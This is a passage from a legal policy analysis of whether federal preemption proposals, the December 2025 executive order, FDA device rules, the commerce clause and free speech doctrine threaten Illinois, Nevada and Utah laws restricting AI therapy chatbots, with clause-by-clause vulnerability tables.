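The licensing argument fares much better under this last test than under the House's comparison with other software. Treating someone's depression commercially without a licence is generally unlawful in Illinois, with or without AI, so a ban on doing it with a chatbot prohibits nothing that would otherwise be legal. Nevada's product ban also passes this test, because it covers only what would be professional care if a person provided it.

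The limits on licensed therapists could also fail this test, because they forbid using AI for work that is lawful without it. Illinois could plausibly argue that the burden of some of its rules is not "undue". For example, reviewing an AI-generated treatment plan before using it takes a therapist little effort. The flat ban on using AI to detect emotions is harder to defend. Nevada's section 8 is even harder to defend because it bars nearly all use of AI in direct care. The Illinois rule on consent for recorded sessions is a much lighter burden and might survive.

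Much depends on how a court describes the activity. The company behind an AI "wellness companion" could say that its users are talking through a bad week, which they could lawfully do with a friend. Illinois would say that the company is providing therapy. The company's description becomes more persuasive the more broadly a state defines therapy, and Illinois defines it very broadly. The practice clause is therefore safe from preemption when applied to an app sold as an AI therapist, but less safe when applied to milder products.

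The White House would also bar states from regulating AI development, which makes Nevada's "specifically programmed" test less secure. It would bar them from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models as well. Nevada's rule against presenting AI as a therapist would probably comply with that limit, because a provider is liable for the system's claims only if the provider knowingly caused them. Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI might not, since the company says users create its characters.

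Utah's rules protect consumers, but they apply only to AI, and the White House did not say clearly whether a consumer protection law must also apply beyond AI to qualify. Telling users that they are talking to AI is hardly an undue burden. The limits on data and advertising burden suppliers more, although human therapists must also keep information confidential.

Nevada's school clause seems to fall under an exemption that covers almost none of the other provisions. The White House would leave alone any requirement on a state's own use of AI, including in services "like law enforcement and public education", and Nevada's section 2 restricts only public schools. A company might object that local districts, not the state, run the schools, but the reference to public education would mean little if districts didn't count. The House moratorium had no such exemption, but a court might still have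 hesitated to read it as stopping a state from running its own schools.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released their draft in June 2026. It would require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits. In return, section 121 would bar states from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any AI model", in the words of McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The ban would expire after three years. It would not apply to generally applicable laws, common law remedies or laws on the use or deployment of AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office.

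Under this draft, it hardly matters whether a therapy clause is a licensing rule, because states could regulate the use of AI even through laws that single it out. The tool clauses fare worst under the other two texts but would survive this one, because they govern what a therapist does with finished software.

Nevada's ban on systems "specifically programmed" to provide care is the hardest case. The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including setting its training objectives, training or fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects courts to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which California had banned the sale of certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and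 the Supreme Court held the sales ban preempted because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". A company could argue that Nevada's ban likewise functions as a command not to train models for therapy.

Nevada has a good reply, since its law prohibits making the system available in the state. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists the distribution and "offering" of AI products among the activities that states could still regulate. A company can also build a therapy app by writing instructions for another company's finished model, which probably isn't development because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The ban is at greater risk when a company trains its own model for therapy. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum similarly thinks that chatbot laws in general are easier to preserve if they govern how companies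 offer a chatbot than if they require changes to its training or design.

Utah's affirmative defence applies more directly to development, since its conditions include keeping records of training data and involving therapists in development. Trahan's office says the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Unlike AB 2013, though, the Utah defence is optional. A supplier would also have little reason to challenge the defence, since winning would remove its protection and leave the charge of unlicensed practice in place.

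The draft may preempt more state laws than its sponsors suggest. Trahan's office names few laws that it would preempt, mostly ones on frontier safety, training data and watermarking. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly also preempt parts of Texas and Colorado law. It might preempt chatbot laws such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act too, if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train their models. Utah's disclosure rules don't seem to require such changes, because a supplier can comply by putting a notice on the screen. California's vetoed SB 903 would have been easier to preempt, because it limited the training of models on psychotherapy data.

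### Results by clause

The moratorium column uses the House version. The Senate compromise would have been harder on the practice clauses, and above all on section 20(a).

| Clause | 2025 moratorium | March 2026 framework | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois 20(a): only licensed people may conduct therapy | Likely to survive: also bars therapy by non-AI software | Likely to survive: unlicensed therapy is unlawful without AI | Likely to survive: does not regulate development |
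| Nevada 7(3) and Utah's older ban on unlicensed practice | Likely to survive: do not depend on AI | Likely to survive: general laws | Likely to survive: general laws |
| Illinois 20(b) and Nevada 8: limits on therapists' use of AI | Exposed: restrict only AI | Exposed: burden work that is lawful without AI | Likely to survive: regulate use |
| Illinois 15: consent before AI is used on recorded sessions | Exposed: only AI triggers the duty | Unclear: the burden may be too light to be "undue" | Likely to survive: regulates use |
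| Nevada 7(1): no presenting AI as a therapist | Exposed: binds only AI providers | Likely to survive: similar claims by people are unlawful | Likely to survive: regulates how companies offer AI |
| Nevada 7(2): no systems specifically programmed to give care | Exposed: bans only AI products | Unclear: follows licensing law but may regulate development | Unclear: bans supply, but because of how a company programmed the system |
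| Nevada 2: no AI doing school counsellors' mental health work | Unclear: no exemption, but concerns the state's own schools | Likely to survive: exemption for public education | Likely to survive: regulates use |
| Utah's affirmative defence | Likely to survive: makes AI easier to deploy | Likely to survive: lightens a burden | Likely to survive: touches development, but is voluntary |
| Utah's rules on disclosure, data and advertising | Exposed: leave out scripted software | Unclear: protect consumers, but apply only to AI | Likely to survive: regulate deployed products |

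### Congress in December 2026

None of these texts has become law. Within months of the Senate vote, Representative Baumgartner revived the idea of a moratorium by introducing the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which would temporarily preempt certain state laws that restrict AI. Blackburn has since introduced a broad AI bill, which Steptoe's *White House releases national AI policy framework* describes as an alternative to the administration's approach. The Future of Privacy Forum counted five major federal bills on chatbots by the time the Great American AI Act appeared.

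McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported that by September 2026 lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but had no quick way to do it. Proposals since then have moved away from broad preemption. The news outlet Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), described three major ones in early December, including a revised bill from Trahan. Each would set up a federal regulator for frontier AI, and none would override stronger state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state AI laws but could bring a federal standard. If that standard only set a minimum, as the three bills would, Illinois and Nevada could keep even their limits on licensed therapists.

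## How the laws would fare under the December 2025 executive order

Without a preemption act, the immediate federal pressure on state AI laws comes from Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025. It directs federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them and look for existing federal powers that might override their laws. The order itself doesn't preempt any law, so a state can keep enforcing its therapy law until a court blocks it or the state gives in.

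### What the order directs agencies to do

The order's text in the Federal Register (2025) commits the government to a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. Five sections put pressure on states:

- Section 3 creates an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- Section 4 gives the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
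- Section 5 makes states with listed laws ineligible for some federal broadband money and has agencies consider similar conditions on other grants.
- Section 6 has the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- Section 7 has the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

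These sections contain no exemption for professional licensing or for generally applicable laws. Section 8 exempts a few subjects, including child safety and a state's own use of AI, but only from the legislative recommendation it commissioned, which was released in March 2026. The Task Force could therefore still sue over a child safety law, as Bullock points out, and agencies could still withhold money because of one. Officials may decide to leave child safety laws and licensing rules alone, but the order does not require them to.

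The order also leaves "onerous" undefined. At a minimum, Commerce must list laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs or that may unconstitutionally compel disclosures. The three therapy laws don't clearly do either, but Commerce can list other laws it considers onerous, and it could easily call the flat bans in Illinois and Nevada onerous in the ordinary sense. Commerce may also name state laws that promote innovation, and Utah's is a reasonable candidate because it keeps therapy chatbots legal.

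The Commerce Department is supposed to list whole laws rather than individual clauses. Illinois's law could therefore be listed because of its limits on licensed therapists, even if the state has a good case that section 20(a), the law's practice clause, is an ordinary licensing rule.

The FCC and FTC proceedings pose less of a threat. According to Bullock, experts on the FCC's powers almost all agree that the Communications Act gives the agency no authority over AI. The FTC's theory concerns laws that force a model to produce false statements, but Nevada's rule against presenting AI as a therapist mostly prevents such statements.

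### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts read this as also limiting what states may do to that commerce. The order names this limit, known as the dormant commerce clause, as a ground for suing. The main recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though the ban mostly affected farmers elsewhere. Under *Ross*, a state law is generally safe unless it purposely favours local businesses over out-of-state ones.

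Critics of state AI laws prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), about an Arizona rule requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. Under *Pike*, a court can strike down even a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

Section 20(a) of the Illinois Act easily passes the *Ross* test. A chatbot company needs a licensed individual to conduct therapy whether it is based in Chicago or San Francisco. The best evidence of protectionism is the state licensing department's statement that the Act protects the jobs of Illinois providers. But the Act protects them from software made anywhere, including Illinois, and a psychologist from another state can apply for an Illinois licence.

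A company would have more to argue under the *Pike* test, since it might have to block Illinois users or maintain a separate product for them. It could cite the Therabot trial as evidence that the ban deprives residents of useful treatment. Illinois would reply that *Pike* distinguished laws on safety, which states have long regulated. The licensing label helps Illinois because it places the clause within that tradition. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess how a legislature weighed a law's benefits and burdens, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in *Ross* that such choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives".

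Bullock expects commerce clause challenges to the best-known state AI laws to fail. He was writing mainly about laws on frontier AI and discrimination, but his reasoning applies at least as well to health care. Nevada's product ban and Utah's rules also treat in-state and out-of-state companies alike, so a commerce clause challenge to them would be weak too, whether or not they are licensing rules.

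### Conflict with FDA rules

The order also directs the Task Force to challenge state laws that existing federal regulations preempt. Bullock expected the Task Force to find few such laws, because there was little federal AI regulation for them to conflict with. For therapy software, the most likely source of conflict is medical device law.

Federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. An app sold as a treatment for depression can therefore need FDA authorisation, while one that only promotes general wellness usually does not. The FDA has cleared some therapy apps built on structured exercises, such as Rejoyn, a prescription app for depression. It had not authorised any generative AI devices for mental health when one of its advisory committees met to discuss them in November 2025.

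If the FDA authorised an AI therapist, its maker could invoke the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which bar states from imposing requirements on a device's safety or effectiveness that differ from federal ones or add to them. The protection depends partly on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the law preempted injury claims over a device that had gone through the FDA's full approval process. The Court had allowed such claims in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), where the FDA had cleared the device because it was substantially equivalent to an older one. The FDA also cleared Rejoyn this way, and the maker of an AI therapist cleared by the same route would have a weaker argument for preemption.

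The licensing label is most useful on this ground because the FDA's regulation on preemption, 21 CFR 808.1, leaves in place state licensing and similar requirements for the practice of medicine and related professions. Section 20(a) fits that description well. The limits on licensed therapists fit it less well because, although they govern professional practice, they single out one kind of device.

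Nevada's ban on systems "specifically programmed" to provide care is the most vulnerable, since it would keep an authorised product off the market without regulating anyone's practice. A company could make a similar complaint about Illinois's section 20(a), which has much the same effect on a chatbot sold directly to the public, but Illinois can at least rely on the FDA regulation.

Courts have disagreed about state bans on products that the FDA has approved. In 2014, a federal court blocked Massachusetts from banning Zohydro, an approved opioid. In 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a preemption challenge to West Virginia's restrictions on the abortion drug mifepristone. Both cases concerned drugs, which come under different provisions from devices, so neither settles how Nevada's law would fare.

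### Free speech and Chiles v. Salazar

Free speech is the most serious ground for challenging these laws, because therapy consists largely of talk. The leading case is *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the Supreme Court decided on March 31, 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, challenged a Colorado law that barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. She used no drugs or physical techniques. The lower courts had treated her counselling as professional conduct that involved speech only incidentally, so they applied a lenient test, which the law passed.

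The Supreme Court reversed, 8 to 1. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that Colorado let Chiles support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to avoid one, so the law discriminated by viewpoint. He also reasoned that calling her words "treatment" did not turn them into conduct, and that holding a licence did not reduce her right to speak. The Court sent the case back for strict scrutiny, under which a state must prove its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It also strongly hinted that Colorado would lose, according to Howe (2026) in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban*.

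Colorado argued that its law belonged to a long tradition of licensing medicine. According to the official summary of the decision, the Court answered that licensing laws "have traditionally addressed qualifications, not dictated a professional's point of view". Section 20(a) sets qualifications for providing therapy and leaves licensed people free to express any view, so this part of *Chiles* supports the section.

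Illinois still can't be sure of winning. The Court also observed that the first state bill to license counsellors dates only from 1976, which is recent for a tradition. Section 20(a) applies only to talk meant to improve someone's mental health, so a challenger could argue that it regulates speech by its content. Justice Elena Kagan wrote separately that a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints would raise "a different and more difficult question". The broad Illinois definition of therapy makes that question harder.

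An Oxford Human Rights Hub commentary on *Chiles v. Salazar* argues that the ruling stripped states of much of their power to regulate psychotherapy. That claim seems too strong for rules on who may practise, because the majority objected to Colorado favouring one viewpoint. But Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that "no one knows what will happen now".

Unlike Chiles, a chatbot company would also have to show that its software's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, to hold that its chatbots' output was speech. If other courts hold that such output is speech, companies could challenge the practice clause more easily, perhaps together with users who want to receive it.

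The Illinois tool clause is more exposed because it restricts therapists, who clearly have speech rights. Illinois can't defend it on the ground that it binds only licence holders, since Colorado's law did too. The ban on AI communicating therapeutically with clients is neutral between viewpoints but depends on content, because a chatbot may discuss appointments but not grief. A therapist could argue that the ban restricts how she speaks to her own clients. Illinois would answer that the words come from the software and that the state is regulating a clinical tool. The ban on detecting emotions is easier to defend because it restricts how a therapist gathers information, not what anyone tells the client.

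Nevada's ban on using AI in direct care raises the same problem. Before *Chiles*, Nevada could have relied on *Tingley v. Ferguson*, in which the federal appeals court that covers Nevada upheld Washington State's similar ban on conversion therapy. The Supreme Court abrogated that decision, so Nevada can no longer rely on it. Nevada's rule against presenting AI as a therapist is safer, since fraud and misleading commercial claims have long had little or no protection.

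Utah's disclosure requirements are also fairly safe, because the Court recognises an exception for laws that make businesses disclose factual, uncontroversial information. A notice that a chatbot is AI fits that exception well, and the exception doesn't depend on licensing. Utah's limits on using a person's messages to target advertisements are less certain to survive, because in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of prescription records for marketing drugs to doctors.

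The federal government has already filed a brief supporting Chiles, and the Justice Department could now argue that if a counsellor's words are speech, so are the words she chooses to deliver through software.

### Where the licensing label helps

Calling a law a licensing rule helps the state when a court considers whether the state is using a power it has long held, as a court may under *Pike* and the FDA's regulation. The label helps much less when a court considers how the law affects speech, because *Chiles* rejected the idea that a state can avoid that question by calling the speech professional treatment. It still has some value in speech cases for rules that only set qualifications.

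The table shows roughly how vulnerable each clause is to challenge on the two stronger grounds. The FDA column assumes that the agency has authorised an AI therapy product, because otherwise a state law would have little to conflict with.

| Clause | Conflict with FDA rules | Free speech |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois 20(a): only licensed people may conduct therapy | Low: FDA rules preserve professional licensing | Moderate: sets qualifications, but covers a lot of talk |
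| Nevada 7(3): people without credentials may not claim to be therapists | Low: does not regulate devices | Low: mainly targets false claims |
| Illinois 20(b) and Nevada 8: limits on therapists' use of AI | Moderate: govern practice, but single out a device | High for bans on AI talking to clients, lower for the rest |
| Illinois 15: consent before AI is used on recorded sessions | Low: a duty of the therapist | Low: requires a factual notice |
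| Nevada 7(1): no presenting AI as a therapist | Moderate: could forbid claims that the FDA allows | Low, unless the claim is true |
| Nevada 7(2): no systems specifically programmed to give care | High: bans the product | Moderate to high: bans software for what it would say |
| Nevada 2: no AI doing school counsellors' mental health work | Low: governs the state's own schools | Low: directs public employees' work |
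| Utah's affirmative defence | Low: voluntary | Low: voluntary |
| Utah's rules on disclosure, data and advertising | Moderate: may add to federal requirements | Low for disclosures, moderate for targeted advertising |

### The threat to broadband money

A state could win on all of these grounds and still lose money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet and Senator Cruz first targeted in 2025. The order would deny states with listed AI laws their "non-deployment" money, which is what remains after they pay for the networks they have already planned, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". About $21 billion will remain across all states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). States had hoped to spend it on things such as digital literacy,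 devices and affordability, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026).

Bullock considers the funding section the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. He quotes two commentators who argued that smaller conservative states with limited budgets and large rural populations need the money, while California and New York can afford to refuse it. Illinois is more like California and New York, with a large budget and Democratic leaders who have political reasons to resist the administration. Utah's Republican leaders have more reason to avoid a conflict with it.

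The comparison is less neat for Nevada and Utah because most people in both states live in cities, though both states also have a lot of thinly populated land that is expensive to connect. When the federal government divided the fund in 2023, Nevada received about $417 million (roughly $130 per resident), Utah $317 million ($95) and Illinois $1.04 billion ($80). The amounts left for other uses will depend on what each state spends on construction.

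Nevada therefore seems the most vulnerable of the three. It has more money at stake per resident and an outright ban that Commerce could easily call onerous. Utah might feel the loss of funds more than Illinois would, but Utah's law is the least likely to be listed. Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that one of Nevada's senators, Catherine Cortez Masto, joined a bipartisan letter in September 2026 asking for the delayed guidance on the leftover funds.

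A state that lost money could sue, arguing that Congress allocated the funds by formula and gave the administration no power to withhold them over unrelated AI laws. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island struck down conditions that tied transport grants to cooperation on immigration enforcement, partly on such grounds. But the BEAD statute makes these decisions unusually hard to challenge. According to Bullock, it lets courts overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct, although states may find ways around that limit. Calling the law a licensing rule would help the state little in such a suit, because its main objection would be the same for any AI law.

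California has faced this kind of pressure. Governor Newsom had until November 1, 2026, to accept a $1.42 billion BEAD grant whose terms would stop the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years (Dayen, 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). California took the money but disputed the terms, and said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). Illinois or Nevada could try the same approach with a therapy law.

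The order also directs agencies to consider conditions on their other discretionary grants, which together exceed $250 billion a year. If a state already has a conflicting law, an agency could require a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts. Under such an agreement, Illinois could keep its Act but let AI therapists operate.

### What has happened by December 2026

Commerce missed its March 11, 2026 deadline to publish its list of onerous laws, though several websites report that it published the list that day. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF) confirmed in a June 22 commentary that neither the list nor the broadband notice tied to it had appeared. The broadband agency had already announced on March 6 that its own guidance would be delayed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).

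On September 3, the agency released rules for a new round of construction grants but put off deciding on other uses of the money and which states would lose access. It then indicated that more guidance was not coming soon (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). The new round began in November and will take about nine months (Neenan, 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*). Commerce does not appear to have published its list by early December, so no state has yet lost broadband money over a therapy law.

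The delay also holds up the FCC's proceeding, which is due only after the list appears. As of June, the FTC's policy statement was more than two months late. According to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, the administration released a proposal in July against state AI laws that it considers ideological, and singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. Therapy laws do not fit that complaint well.

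The Justice Department has moved faster. It set up the Task Force on January 9, 2026, and in April it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the same Colorado law. According to WLF, the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement that day, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. In August, the department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The Minnesota filing suggests that the department may oppose a state AI law even when its purpose is to protect people.

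The department does not appear to have challenged any state's AI therapy law by early December. In both Colorado and Minnesota it supported a company that had already sued, and WLF expects the department to have more difficulty with cases it brings alone. The Colorado win is also a poor guide to how Illinois would do, because Colorado's governor had criticised his state's law and its attorney general quickly agreed to a pause. Illinois legislators passed their Act unanimously and would probably expect the state to defend it.
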